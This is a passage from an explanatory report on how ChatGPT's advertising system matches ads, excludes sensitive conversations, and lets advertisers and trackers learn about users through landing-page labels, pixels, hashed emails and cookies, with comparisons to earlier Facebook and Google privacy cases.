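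The gains could also be smaller in the live system. The test had no bids and gave competing ads no hints, whereas real competitors can write their own. Zhang and colleagues also didn't check whether the ads that moved up were more relevant. Most importantly for long conversations, their programs ranked ads for individual questions, so the results can't show how ChatGPT's ad system weighs older messages in a thread.

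ChatGPT's ad matching seems to have been still fairly crude in summer 2026. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, collected ChatGPT's responses to 50,006 commercial prompts in July and found ads on about 26% of them. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that 14.35% of the ads were no closer to their prompt than to a randomly chosen one. The share ranged from 2.6% for prompts about pets to 54.2% for news and politics. An ad with no visible link to the question is weak evidence that the system analyzed the user closely, although it may mean that no better ad was available.

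Emma Lurie and colleagues ran 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. Over roughly 127,000 conversations, they recorded 3,602 ads, or about one for every 35 conversations. Accounts representing people from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The odds of getting an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, or about 18% for an extra $10,000. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from differences between the simulated conversations, advertisers' targeting or something else in the system.

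### Keeping ads away from sensitive conversations

OpenAI is supposed to withhold ads from some conversations, however well they match. At launch, the company promised not to show them in conversations about all "sensitive or regulated topics". The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) had already objected in January that OpenAI hadn't explained what counted as sensitive or who would decide.

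OpenAI has since published detailed rules but also narrowed the exclusion. In April it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations where users seek medical, legal or financial advice, though it continued to block them in conversations it considers sensitive. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* noted in August that the launch announcement still contained the broader promise.

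The current rules, in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), date from 20 November. To protect users, OpenAI excludes conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and conversations that show significant mental distress or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. It also excludes "personal vulnerability", such as grief, loneliness, unstable housing and serious financial hardship. Political content is on a separate list, meant mainly to protect advertisers' brands. That entry covers campaigning, advocacy and persuasion, so it may not include a user's question about how a new tax would affect their family.

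The system has to detect that someone has depression before it can keep ads away from them, so the safeguard depends on the kind of inference that worries critics. This has no obvious alternative, because a system that never looked for sensitive subjects would place ads beside them. A company could limit the harm by using the inference only to block ads and then deleting it. But OpenAI's placement rules only cover where ads may appear, not whether a fact from a sensitive passage can help choose an ad after the conversation has moved on.

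The rules also suit short conversations better than long ones. OpenAI considers whether a sensitive subject is central to the discussion, and a passing reference doesn't necessarily exclude a conversation from ads. That is sensible for a single question that mentions a headache, but in a thread of 40 messages, almost every personal fact is a passing reference. As someone discusses more, each disclosure becomes less central, and the thread can more easily remain eligible for ads.

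OpenAI excludes conversations about "serious" financial hardship from ads, but it doesn't define "serious", so much depends on judgement. It bans ads for credit repair, debt settlement and debt assistance, but approved advertisers in the United States can run ads for credit cards, personal loans and car loans. Someone who writes that they can't pay the rent should see no ads, while someone who writes that money will be tight after the baby arrives could well see an ad for a loan.

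There seems to be no public audit showing how well the system makes these distinctions. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asks how a language model could reliably tell which of billions of personal questions are sensitive. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts, but these were commercial queries, not accounts of anyone's illness. As Search Engine Journal explained, the figure can't show whether OpenAI broke its own rules.

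A proper audit would run pairs of scripted conversations that differ only in whether the user mentions something like a diagnosis, and count the ads in each. It would also vary how early and how often the diagnosis comes up.

Even a low error rate would matter because 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Suppose users who can get ads have ten million sensitive conversations a week, and the system catches 98% of them. It would miss 200,000. If ads appeared in those conversations as often as they did for Lurie's simulated accounts, about 5,600 ads would appear in sensitive conversations every week.

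### The used-car thread, read three ways

Ads could probably still appear in the used-car thread. An expected baby is not in itself a sensitive health condition, a planned move is not unstable housing, and shorter working hours are not obviously serious hardship. The user also mentions all three only in passing, in a conversation about cars.

The ads the system could match to a conversation depend on how much information it uses. Suppose ChatGPT's memory includes details from older conversations showing that the user has a two-year-old and missed two credit-card payments in September.

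| Material used | What the system could work out | Ads that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Last message only | The user is comparing the trunks of two things, probably cars | Cars in general |
| Whole thread | The user has up to $12,000 for a car, is expecting a baby within weeks, will soon earn less and is moving in March | Family cars, child seats, car loans, moving companies |
| Whole thread and memory | All of the above, and the user has a toddler and has recently struggled to pay a bill | Double strollers, personal loans, credit monitoring |

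Only the last row requires the personalisation setting to be on. With it off, OpenAI's rules still allow an ad to be based on everything in the second row. That ad would be contextual by OpenAI's definition, even though it could depend on the user's family, income and housing plans all at once. It is not known whether ChatGPT's ad system combines facts from different parts of a thread in this way.

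Samantha Jacobson, who runs OpenAI's monetisation partnerships, told an industry audience that who a person is "matters less" than what they are trying to do at that moment, according to Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers*. She was contrasting ChatGPT's ads with older targeting based on facts such as where people live and how many children they have.

That contrast is clear for a search like "used cars under $12,000". It is harder to draw in the used-car thread, because the user wants a car that suits a growing family on a smaller income. The system can't fully describe the task without describing the person. It still wouldn't need the user's name, and it could delete those personal details as soon as it had chosen an ad.

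The example is deliberately revealing, and most threads are much shorter. In a three-message thread about only prices and trunk space, the first two rows of the table would be nearly the same. The toddler and the missed payments could then affect the ad only through memory.

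## What advertisers can learn about the conversation

OpenAI promises that advertisers get only totals, such as views and clicks, and never see a user's chats. If a user messages an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages. No public evidence suggests that OpenAI has broken this promise.

A click takes the user to the advertiser's own website, where the advertiser deals with one visitor at a time. The landing page's address can include a label for the ad group, which the advertiser may have built around a particular need. If the visitor signs up or buys something, the advertiser can store that need with the visitor's name. ChatGPT's ad matching is probably too loose at the moment for one click to prove much about anyone, but a click can still considerably raise the odds that the visitor has that need.

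### From a click to a named customer

The user in the used-car thread mentioned in passing that a baby was due. Suppose the car dealer from the earlier example wants customers who are expecting a baby.

1. The dealer creates an ad group called "expecting parents", with the context hint "roomy used cars for couples expecting a baby". The ad itself reads "Roomy used cars under $12,000".
2. In the ad group's settings, the dealer enters the label "expecting", which OpenAI's system will add to the landing page address.
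3. The ad appears below an answer in the used-car thread. The user clicks, and the dealer's site opens with the label in its address.
4. The user books a test drive and leaves a name and phone number. The dealer's software saves the label with the booking.

The dealer now has a named person on file under "expecting", even though it hasn't seen any of the conversation and the user saw only an ad for roomy cars.

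OpenAI's tools support all of this. According to OpenAI's *Measure Results*, advertisers can add their own text to the landing page address for each campaign, ad group or ad. They can also insert codes that OpenAI's system replaces with the ID number of the ad group or ad when it delivers the ad. Even without such labels, the page itself may reveal what the person needs, because OpenAI's *Create ads for ChatGPT* advises advertisers to link to a specific product page rather than a general homepage.

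Users are unlikely to notice the label. When an ad opens inside ChatGPT's iPhone app, the screen shows the name of the site but not the complete address. OpenAI tells advertisers who want to check their labels to copy the full link.

Real ads already have labels like these. Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* describes ChatGPT traffic that a researcher recorded on phones whose owners had agreed to it. In a conversation about the NBA playoffs, an ad from the ticket seller Gametime had the labels "nba" and "playoffs" in its web address. An ad in a conversation about flights to Beijing had "vflight_beijing_03". Some labels, such as "chatgptpilot_trav3" on an ad from the clothing company Aritzia, would mean nothing to an outsider. All of Buchodi's examples describe products, topics or campaigns, and none describes a personal circumstance such as a pregnancy.

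### What measurement firms do with the label

Many advertisers hire measurement firms to work out which ads bring in customers. Several of these firms have published setup guides for ChatGPT ads. Rockerbox's *OpenAI* and Northbeam's *Tracking for OpenAI* each provide a template that puts the campaign, ad group and ad numbers into the landing page address. Northbeam then matches each visit to the ad group it came from.

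Advertisers can still link a customer to an ad after the customer switches to another channel, such as the phone. CallRail's *ChatGPT Ads* explains how to tie phone calls and completed forms to a campaign, ad group and ad. CallRail's software changes the phone number on the advertiser's website for visitors who arrive from ChatGPT ads, so the advertiser can tell where callers to that number came from. According to Branch's *Enable OpenAI Ads*, Branch, a firm that mainly measures apps, credits installs and purchases to ad clicks with help from its own identity database, which it calls a "Persona graph".

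AnyTrack's *ChatGPT Ads UTM Parameters* describes the labels most explicitly. OpenAI's codes produce ID numbers rather than names, so advertisers who use them have to look up which ad group each number refers to. AnyTrack recommends the numbers because they need less upkeep, but advertisers can type readable labels instead. Either way, AnyTrack stores the label with the click and attaches it to any later conversion.

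AnyTrack can also send this information to the advertiser's other advertising platforms and build custom audiences from it. The dealer could put everyone with the "expecting" label into an audience and advertise child seats to them on another site. These later ads would be behavioural, even though the original ad in ChatGPT was contextual.

These guides show what advertisers can do with the labels, but not how often advertisers use them to record personal needs. Their examples are ordinary, such as "spring-sale", and the stated purpose is to find out which ads make money. Search advertisers have long used labels in the same way.

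OpenAI's assurance that advertisers receive only aggregated information is still accurate for its own reports. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* explains that these reports show how a campaign performs, not what individual users do. But the advertiser creates the individual record on its own site, using a label that OpenAI's system delivered. A user who reads the assurance probably won't expect this.

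### How much one click reveals

Not everyone who clicks on the dealer's ad is expecting a child. Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the share who are:

P(expecting | click) = P(click | expecting) × P(expecting) / P(click)

P(expecting | click) is the probability that someone who clicked is expecting a child. "Click" means that the person saw the ad and clicked on it.

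Suppose 10% of users are expecting a child, and 3% of them see the ad and click. The answer then depends on how many other users click too. If only 0.1% of them do, the calculation is

(0.03 × 0.10) / (0.03 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 0.90) = 0.0030 / 0.0039 ≈ 77%

If 1% of them do, the probability drops to 25%. The table shows both cases for 100,000 users.

| | Close match (0.1% of others click) | Loose match (1% of others click) |
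|---|---|---|
| Clicks from 10,000 users who are expecting | 300 | 300 |
| Clicks from 90,000 other users | 90 | 900 |
| Share of clicks from users who are expecting | 77% | 25% |

How much an advertiser learns from a click depends mostly on the ratio between the two click rates. Expecting parents are 30 times as likely to click as other people in the close match, and three times as likely in the loose match. If both groups clicked equally often, the probability would stay at 10% after a click.

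For an ad like the dealer's, the loose match seems much more likely. Context hints don't restrict who sees an ad, and in ranking tests by Zhang and colleagues, they typically moved an ad up by only about one place. Roomy cars also appeal to people with large dogs or three older children. And some of ChatGPT's matches are odd. One user in Buchodi's research was planning a trip to see the Great Wall and the Forbidden City, and got an ad for Chinese food delivery from Grubhub. The landing page label was "nbchinese", and anyone who took it as a sign of what the user wanted would have been wrong.

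A close match is more plausible for something like maternity clothes, since few people who aren't pregnant have reason to click on the ad. But a click on that ad would suggest a pregnancy on any website, and the user can tell that from the ad. The most reliable labels are therefore probably on ads whose subject already reveals the need. Critics worry more about labels that describe something the ad doesn't mention, but those labels are also more likely to be wrong.

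The 10% starting figure is also generous. The United States has about 3.6 million births a year, so roughly 2% of adults are expecting a child at any given time, counting both parents. If the starting figure is 2%, the close match gives 38% and the loose match about 6%. The share is presumably higher among people who ask about family cars, so 10% may be reasonable for them.

The dealer can improve on a weak guess using the pages a visitor reads. Suppose expecting parents are five times as likely as the ad's other visitors to read a page about fitting infant seats. In the loose case, the probability that a visitor who reads it is an expecting parent rises from 25% to about 63%. The dealer doesn't know the click rates in advance, but it could estimate the starting probability by asking some customers from that ad group whether they need an infant seat. If a quarter say yes, it can apply the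 same figure to those it didn't ask.

Better matching would make clicks more revealing. *AdsWorldEngine* (2026) describes a chatbot advertising system trained to avoid irrelevant ads, because its developers considered a bad match more disruptive than a missed one. The final round of training reduced the rate of wrongly accepted ads by 12.71% and the rate of correctly accepted ones by only 0.78%. If the click rates in the loose case changed by the same proportions, the probability would rise only from 25% to about 27%. Much larger improvements would raise it further, and they would come from trying to show fewer irrelevant ads, which users also want.

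A weak signal can still matter to some advertisers. The loan company in the earlier auction example used the hint "car loans for households whose income is about to fall". A lender might want to know that an applicant is somewhat more likely than average to lose income soon, even if the guess is usually wrong. The applicant would have no reason to suspect that the lender had this information.

### Earlier leaks at Facebook and Google

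Advertising systems have revealed private facts before, even when the company reported only totals. *Privacy Violations Using Microtargeted Ads* (Korolova, 2011) showed how an advertiser could learn things that a Facebook user had hidden from other people.

The advertiser needed to know enough about one person, such as their age, town and employer, to describe an audience that included nobody else. It then ran several copies of an ad for that audience, each restricted to a different value of the trait it wanted to learn, such as sexual orientation. Facebook reported only the number of views for each copy, but since only one person could see any of them, the advertiser could learn the trait from which copy had views.

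Korolova also described a simpler method based on clicks. Facebook applied targeting options as strict rules, so anyone who clicked on a narrowly targeted ad had the targeted traits listed in Facebook's records. The advertiser could then try to identify that visitor on its own site. The used-car example works in much the same way, but ChatGPT's context hints aren't strict rules, so a click only makes the trait more likely.

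Korolova told Facebook about the problem on 13 July 2010, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Privacy violations using microtargeted ads* (Korolova, 2010). A week later, Facebook changed its system to discourage campaigns that could reach fewer than about 20 people. This made the method harder to use, but an advertiser could still get around the limit by creating fake accounts. Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018), in *Facebook's Advertising Platform*, showed that advertisers could still aim an ad at a single person without that person knowing they were the only one to see it.

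Google's case involved search terms. When someone follows a link, their browser usually sends the new site the address of the page they came from, in a line of data called the referrer header. The addresses of Google's results pages used to include the search terms, so if someone searched for a bankruptcy lawyer and clicked on a result, the lawyer's site could receive the exact search.

Paloma Gaos, a Google user in California, sued over this in 2010, and the case became a class action. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million, mostly to research and advocacy groups rather than users. In 2019 the US Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to consider whether the users had suffered the kind of harm that lets people sue in federal court. In 2023 a court approved a later settlement of $23 million. Google admitted no wrongdoing, and no court made a final ruling on whether the practice was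 illegal.

By then Google had changed the practice. From 2011 it gradually removed search terms from the referrer header for ordinary results, and in 2014 it did the same for ads. But advertisers can still have Google put the keyword that triggered an ad in the landing page's address, which gives the site a good indication of what the person searched for, though not their exact words.

ChatGPT's ad system is closer to Google's current practice than to the practice that led to the lawsuit, because OpenAI doesn't pass on what users type. This supports the companies' view that chatbot ads are search ads with a longer query. But a search ad's label usually reflects what the person typed into the search box, because the keyword has to resemble the query. The dealer's label refers to a baby, which the user may have mentioned days earlier in a thread about cars.

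### Customer lists

Advertisers can also upload a list of contact details they already have, called a custom audience, so that OpenAI's system can include or exclude matching users. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* explains that the list can contain Android advertising IDs, which identify individual phones, as well as email addresses and phone numbers. The emails and phone numbers can be plain or hashed, meaning that a formula has turned them into strings of characters. Advertisers can raise their maximum bid for people on a list up to tenfold, or lower it to a tenth.

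In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) tested the system by running two ads in ChatGPT for the news site 404 Media. Both carried a warning that OpenAI hires people to read users' chats and a link to an article about it. In the context hint, Cox asked for "people searching for topics that discuss privacy" and people asking about current technology. Cox also looked at the options for uploading lists and noted that the advertiser can be a large business or "essentially a random person". OpenAI didn't answer when asked whether it hashes contact details that arrive unhashed, as Meta does. It said it deletes uploaded files after processing, usually within 24 hours.

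OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can show ads only to people on one of these lists or change bids for them. Advertisers can use smaller lists only to exclude people. OpenAI doesn't show advertisers which people it has matched.

The minimum of 25,000 matched users makes Korolova's first method much harder, since a campaign can't target a list containing just one person. It also applies after exclusions, so an advertiser can't include 25,000 people and then exclude all but one. Location targeting may leave a gap, because campaigns can also target a single region or US media market, and OpenAI's page doesn't mention whether at least 25,000 matched users must remain after that. If not, someone could upload a large list of people who nearly all live elsewhere, then target the region where the intended person lives.

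A large minimum audience size does not protect visitors who identify themselves, however. Suppose an insurer uploads the email addresses of 40,000 customers, and enough of them match. It targets them with a hint about comparing insurance policies, and the ad leads to a page where customers log in. The insurer would then have the names of customers who may be thinking of leaving, and it could decide whom to offer a discount. For now, OpenAI offers no personalised ads in the European Economic Area and Switzerland and tells advertisers to avoid custom audiences in campaigns there, so in practice they are unavailable.

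### Trackers on chatbot websites

Information can also leave a chatbot's website even when nobody clicks on an ad. Many websites contain trackers, code from other companies that measures traffic or supports advertising. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) checked 20 popular chatbots for trackers. They created a new account on each, sent the message "pregnancy test near me", and searched the resulting web traffic for the message and the user's identity.

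Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent information to at least one outside company. The researchers found several kinds of leak:

- Three smaller services, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from the conversation to Microsoft Clarity. Clarity is a session replay tool, which records what appears on a visitor's screen so that the site's owner can review it. It also received the user's name and email address.
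- Genspark put the full message into a request to Google Maps, in order to display a map.
- Kimi, a Chinese chatbot, included the message in the page title, which then reached Google's advertising services.
- Fifteen chatbots sent outside companies the web address or ID of the conversation. An ID doesn't contain the text, but it lets the recipient connect several pieces of data to the same chat.

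ChatGPT was among the fifteen, but the researchers didn't find the message or any keywords from it in the data that outside companies received. Seven of the chatbots offered private or temporary modes, and the researchers found no content or identity reaching outside companies in those modes.

The test used one short message per chatbot, in a browser that didn't block trackers. It shows what the sites sent in that session but not what the recipients did with it. The recipients were analytics and advertising companies, not necessarily the businesses whose ads appeared in the chat. Still, a company that receives the text of a conversation learns far more than one that receives only a label after someone clicks an ad.

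On 30 April 2026, OpenAI told users that it was also sending limited data, such as cookie IDs and email addresses, to advertising partners to promote its own products on sites like Instagram. WIRED found the setting that allows this switched on by default in two free accounts, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. OpenAI says it doesn't share conversations this way, so the partners may learn that someone uses ChatGPT but not what they discuss.

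### Ad networks for smaller chatbots

OpenAI runs its own ad system, so it can choose ads without sending the conversation to another company. Smaller chatbots often rely on outside ad networks. To match an ad to a conversation, a network needs the message, a summary of it or at least its topic.

The Capitol Forum's *DeepAI Chatbot Displaying Unauthorized Amazon Ads* (2026) describes more than 50 chats that a reporter started in March 2026 with DeepAI, a chatbot and image generator. The reporter posed as a 12-year-old each time and asked about subjects such as health, religion, sexual orientation and immigration status. DeepAI showed ads in response to 45 of 52 prompts. When the reporter mentioned a positive pregnancy test in one message and depression in another, the ads were for related products.

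DeepAI's founder, Kevin Baragona, said the company works with the ad networks Koah and Thrad, among others. He said the system generated the ads almost in real time by combining the user's prompt with the product, and that the brand buying the ad didn't receive the user's messages. It isn't clear who did. Baragona said Thrad hadn't served the ads, and Koah said it hadn't either. Amazon, whose audiobook company Audible appeared in several of the ads, said unknown third parties had created those ads without permission.

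Ads written this way could also reveal part of the conversation. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, noticed that the ads repeated many of the words in the prompts. If a buyer later sees the wording of each ad a person clicked, it can work out part of what that person typed. The Capitol Forum didn't establish whether buyers get that wording.

Baragona's assurance has the same gap as OpenAI's. Iesha White of Check My Ads, a group that monitors the advertising industry, pointed out that the brand's own site collects information about visitors once they click. DeepAI's privacy policy also allows outside advertisers to use cookies and similar tools to record how people use its site. A user who trusts a chatbot company with a conversation may therefore have to trust several other companies, including some that even the reporter couldn't identify.

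### What a series of ads reveals

So far, each advertiser has learned about a user from clicks on its own ads. Someone who could see all the ads a person gets might learn more, even without clicks. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Facebook ads.

The data came from 891 Australians who installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads Facebook showed them. It covered 435,314 ad views between 2021 and 2023, about 490 per person. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, described each ad, then summarized what the ads in each browsing session suggested about the viewer. It predicted six of the viewer's traits from those summaries alone. The table compares its accuracy with the better of two simple methods: always guessing the most common group in national statistics, or guessing at random in proportion to each group's size.

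| Trait | Better simple method | Gemini, full ad history |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 49.9% | 74.9% |
| Age bracket | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Education | 26.6% | 44.9% |
| Employment | 56.7% | 62.0% |
| Preferred party | 19.9% | 39.9% |
| Income bracket | 9.3% | 9.1% |

The ads clearly contained information about people's gender, age, education and politics. They contained only a little about employment and didn't help the model find the right income bracket. The model was wrong more often than right about age, education and party, although Chen and colleagues describe its accuracy as high. Its age guesses were usually close, off by less than one bracket on average.

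A single session, with about seven ads on average, revealed less, and the model got gender right 59% of the time. Newer models did better on a sample of 100 sessions. GPT-5 reached 76%, slightly above the 74% average for six people who looked at the same ads.

These results don't transfer directly to ChatGPT. Facebook used records of people's behaviour to choose many of its ads, so the ads partly reflected profiles that Facebook already had. With the personalisation setting off, ChatGPT's ads should instead reflect conversation topics, which can be easier to infer from ads than personal traits. One account in Buchodi's research received six ads in six conversations, including one for a tour of the Great Wall and one for flights to Beijing. Anyone who saw those two ads could guess that the user was planning a trip to China.

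ChatGPT also shows fewer ads than Facebook. Lurie's simulated accounts saw about one ad for every 35 conversations. At that rate, a user would see seven ads, the number in an average Facebook session, after around 245 conversations. People who mostly ask about shopping would see that many much sooner, since SE Ranking found ads on about a quarter of commercial prompts.

Few outsiders can see the whole series of ads. Chen and colleagues were most concerned about browser extensions, such as coupon finders, that have permission to read web pages. On ChatGPT's website, such an extension could usually read the conversation too, so it would hardly need the ads. An individual advertiser knows only about its own ads. A measurement firm that works for many advertisers could in principle connect several clicks by the same person, although its contracts may forbid that.

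## What the chatbot company keeps and what advertisers send back

In 2009, FTC staff counted an ad as contextual only if the company kept data about the person's activities no longer than it took to deliver the ad. ChatGPT's ads fail that condition whether the personalisation setting is on or off. OpenAI keeps the thread and a history of the user's ads, and advertisers can tell it what the user bought afterwards. Turning the setting off limits how OpenAI may use these records to choose ads, but advertisers can still send reports, and none of the ad controls clearly deletes them.

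### What remains after an ad

Suppose an ad for child seats appears in the used-car thread. OpenAI keeps the thread until the user deletes it, and ChatGPT's memory may hold details from it, such as the expected baby. People want to return to old conversations, and ChatGPT had saved chats and memory long before it had ads, so neither record exists for advertising.

OpenAI also keeps two records that exist only because of ads. The first is a history of the ads a user has viewed or interacted with. The second is a set of topics that OpenAI uses to make ads more relevant. Search Engine Land described an early version of the settings that listed these topics as "interests". For this user, a topic might be family cars or baby products. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page how specific a topic can be, but users can see theirs in the settings.

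Taken literally, the FTC staff's condition seems too strict, because it would rule out ads in any chatbot that saves conversations, even if the ad system never looked at an old one. A fairer test is whether the company keeps anything because it showed an ad. ChatGPT fails this test too, since its ad history and topics have no purpose besides advertising.

OpenAI says clicks on ads don't go into ChatGPT's memory. But a user can select "Ask ChatGPT" to discuss an ad. ChatGPT can refer to that conversation in later chats, and if the user lets past chats influence ads, the conversation can also affect which ads they see later.

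Ads can also open in a browser inside the ChatGPT app, which lets OpenAI see where the user goes after the click, according to Buchodi. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says the company may collect data from its in-app browser, depending on the user's controls.

### What users can switch off or delete

ChatGPT has several controls that sound alike but do different things.

| What the user does | What this stops or removes | What it leaves |
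|---|---|---|
| Turns off ad personalisation | Use of other threads, ad history and topics to choose ads | Ads based on the current thread, and probably the stored records |
| Turns off only "past chats and memory" | Use of past chats and memory to choose ads | Use of ad history and topics |
| Deletes ads data | Ad history and topics | Chats and memories |
| Deletes a chat or a memory | That chat or memory | Possibly topics based on it |
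| Uses Temporary Chat | Ads in that chat, and use of memory | A copy of the chat for up to 30 days, or longer for safety or legal reasons |
| Switches to the ad-free Free plan | All ads | Chats and memories, with lower usage limits |

When a user deletes ads data, OpenAI stops using it to show ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days. It also removes deleted chats and memories within 30 days, though it can keep them longer for reasons such as complying with a subpoena or investigating abuse. If the user allowed OpenAI to train its models on a chat, OpenAI may also keep a version that it had already separated from the user's account.

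OpenAI doesn't explain whether deleting a chat also deletes the topics drawn from it. It also doesn't rule out recreating those topics if a user deletes them but keeps the chat. To be reasonably sure that the baby won't influence later ads, the user would have to delete the chat, the ads data and any memory of the baby, or turn personalisation off.

### How a purchase gets back to OpenAI

None of these controls stops an advertiser from reporting a sale. Suppose the user clicks on the child-seat ad and buys a seat for $180. OpenAI's developer guides *JavaScript Pixel* and *Conversions API* explain how the advertiser can report the sale to OpenAI.

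1. When the user clicks, OpenAI's system adds a click reference to the landing page's address.
2. The shop has installed OpenAI's pixel on its site. The pixel copies the click reference into a cookie, which lasted 30 days in the version that Buchodi examined.
3. As the user looks around, the pixel can report the pages and products they view, what they add to the basket and when they start to pay.
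4. When the user buys the seat, the pixel reports the order. The shop's own server can also report it through the Conversions API, a direct connection to OpenAI's servers.
5. OpenAI's system uses the click reference to link the order to the click, and adds one sale to the shop's total.

OpenAI describes the click reference as "privacy-preserving". It is encrypted with a key that only OpenAI has, so the only part the shop can read is the time it was created. The encryption protects the user from the shop but hides nothing from OpenAI, which created the reference to recognise the click later.

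The server route doesn't depend on the user's browser, so an ad blocker can't stop it. It also accepts reports of in-store purchases and phone orders if the advertiser sends them within seven days. Advertisers can add the following details to a report, most of them optional.

| Detail | Form in which OpenAI receives it |
|---|---|
| Email address and customer number | Hashed |
| Country, city and postcode | Readable |
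| IP address and type of browser | Readable |
| Product, quantity and price | Readable |
| Address of the web page | Readable, but without the labels at the end |

OpenAI encourages advertisers to send every conversion they are permitted to share, including those without a click reference, so the shop may report purchases by people who never clicked on a ChatGPT ad. OpenAI says advertisers can also share data from Google Analytics, Google's tool for measuring website traffic. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI first told users about purchase data in its privacy policy of 30 April 2026, almost three months after the ads began.

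### Matching a buyer by email address

Without a click reference, OpenAI needs another way to recognise the buyer. The advertiser can supply a hashed email address, or the pixel can collect one itself through a feature called automatic advanced matching. If a visitor types an email address into a form the pixel recognises, the pixel hashes the address in the browser and sends it with the report.

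To be useful here, hashed data must still let companies match people, so hashing is not anonymisation. OpenAI uses a standard formula called SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 64 characters and always gives the same string for the same text. For example, test@example.com becomes a string that starts with 973dfe46. If the buyer gave the shop the same address that they use for ChatGPT, OpenAI can hash the address in its own records and see that the two strings are identical.

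Hashing protects the address from others. Someone who steals the list can't read the addresses and has to guess them one at a time. But OpenAI doesn't need to guess, because it already has its users' addresses. If the buyer has no ChatGPT account, OpenAI may learn little from the hashed address.

Automatic matching seems to be common. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, Buchodi (2026) studied several months of traffic from 936 pixels. Automatic matching was on for 638 of the 881 pixels whose setting was known, including those of every lender in the sample. In 685 reports, the pixel had collected personal details itself, from forms, the visible text of pages and the data that websites pass to their other trackers. Advertisers had supplied the details in 255 reports.

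OpenAI tells advertisers that automatic matching sends no raw customer information. In Buchodi's traffic, email addresses, phone numbers and names were hashed, but postcodes, which the pixel collected from forms more often than anything else, were not. The pixel has a list of fields to skip, including passwords, card numbers, dates of birth and diagnoses.

### A cookie that works without a click

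Buchodi also found an identifier that can reach OpenAI when someone visits an advertiser's site without clicking on an ad. While a person uses ChatGPT, ChatGPT's site creates a random code, and OpenAI's server links it to the person's account. OpenAI stores the code for a year in a browser cookie called __obi. If the same browser later opens a site with OpenAI's pixel, it sends the cookie to OpenAI.

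On Buchodi's phone, 12 commercial websites sent the same code to OpenAI. In the wider traffic, 12 of 30 codes appeared with more than one advertiser, and one appeared with ten. People who weren't logged in also got a code, which stayed the same for at least 27 days. This closely resembles the tracking that FTC staff described in 2009, in which an advertising network recognised the same traveller on a newspaper's site.

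Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's new ad tracker may know what you do after you leave* pointed out that Buchodi could see the code arrive at OpenAI but not what OpenAI's servers did with it. OpenAI could add the visits to a person's account, but nobody outside the company has seen it do so. The cookie also doesn't work on iPhones or in Safari, and only about one in five ChatGPT sessions set up the code. Buchodi didn't test Chrome on desktop computers.

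OpenAI lists __obi as an analytics cookie, although advertisers' pixels send it back. Buchodi asked OpenAI why, and whether people who accept analytics cookies but refuse marketing cookies still get it. OpenAI's support team acknowledged the email but answered neither question. Those people probably do still get the cookie, because every code that Buchodi could decode had been approved under the analytics choice.

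### Who can opt out of personalisation

OpenAI lets advertisers exclude a report from "future user-level personalization", whether they send it through the pixel or the Conversions API, but reports are included by default. Unless the child-seat shop changes that setting, OpenAI may use the purchase to personalise what this user sees, as well as to measure the ad. "Future" may mean any later use, or it may refer to a feature that OpenAI hasn't launched yet.

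Advertisers are supposed to exclude a person's purchases from personalisation when that person opts out on the advertiser's own site. In its data processing addendum for advertisers, OpenAI (2026) agrees to handle reports of excluded purchases only on the advertiser's behalf, but only for people in Europe, the United Kingdom and 20 US states with broad privacy laws. Those states include California but not New York. An advertiser can still exclude a New Yorker's purchase from personalisation, but the addendum doesn't limit OpenAI to handling that report on the advertiser's behalf.

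The user's setting in ChatGPT probably overrides the advertiser's default when OpenAI chooses ads. In its US policy, OpenAI writes that it personalises ads "subject to your settings", and it makes no exception for data from advertisers. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers the United Kingdom, explicitly requires the user's consent before OpenAI uses information from advertisers to make ads more relevant. People who refuse get generic ads, based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device.

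OpenAI's help page for users lists what the company stops using when a user turns personalisation off, but the list doesn't mention purchases. The page also describes ads as based on "information that stays within ChatGPT", which is hard to reconcile with a policy about using information from advertisers. Either OpenAI doesn't yet use purchases this way in the United States, or the help page is incomplete.

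OpenAI also doesn't explain whether an American who turns personalisation off is removed from advertisers' custom audiences. Its help page lists advertisers' targeting choices among the signals it uses whether or not personalisation is on. But OpenAI advises against using custom audiences where personalisation is unavailable, which implies that it considers them a form of personalisation.

The personalisation setting probably doesn't stop ad measurement. The main text of OpenAI's US policy applies the user's settings to personalisation but not to measurement, although a table later in the policy could be read as applying them to both. In Europe, OpenAI relies on its own "legitimate interests" rather than consent as the legal basis for measurement.

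The ad controls also don't appear to delete purchase reports, since OpenAI describes "Delete ads data" as clearing only the ad history and topics. Users may be able to get the reports deleted through a formal request, depending on where they live. OpenAI's addendum sets no fixed limit on how long the company may keep them, and its UK part allows whatever period the contract and the law require or permit.

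OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* (2026) allow it to use the data an advertiser sends back to build custom audiences for that advertiser and to develop and improve OpenAI's own products and services. The terms neither mention nor exclude training language models on this data.

### What the ad system learns from purchases

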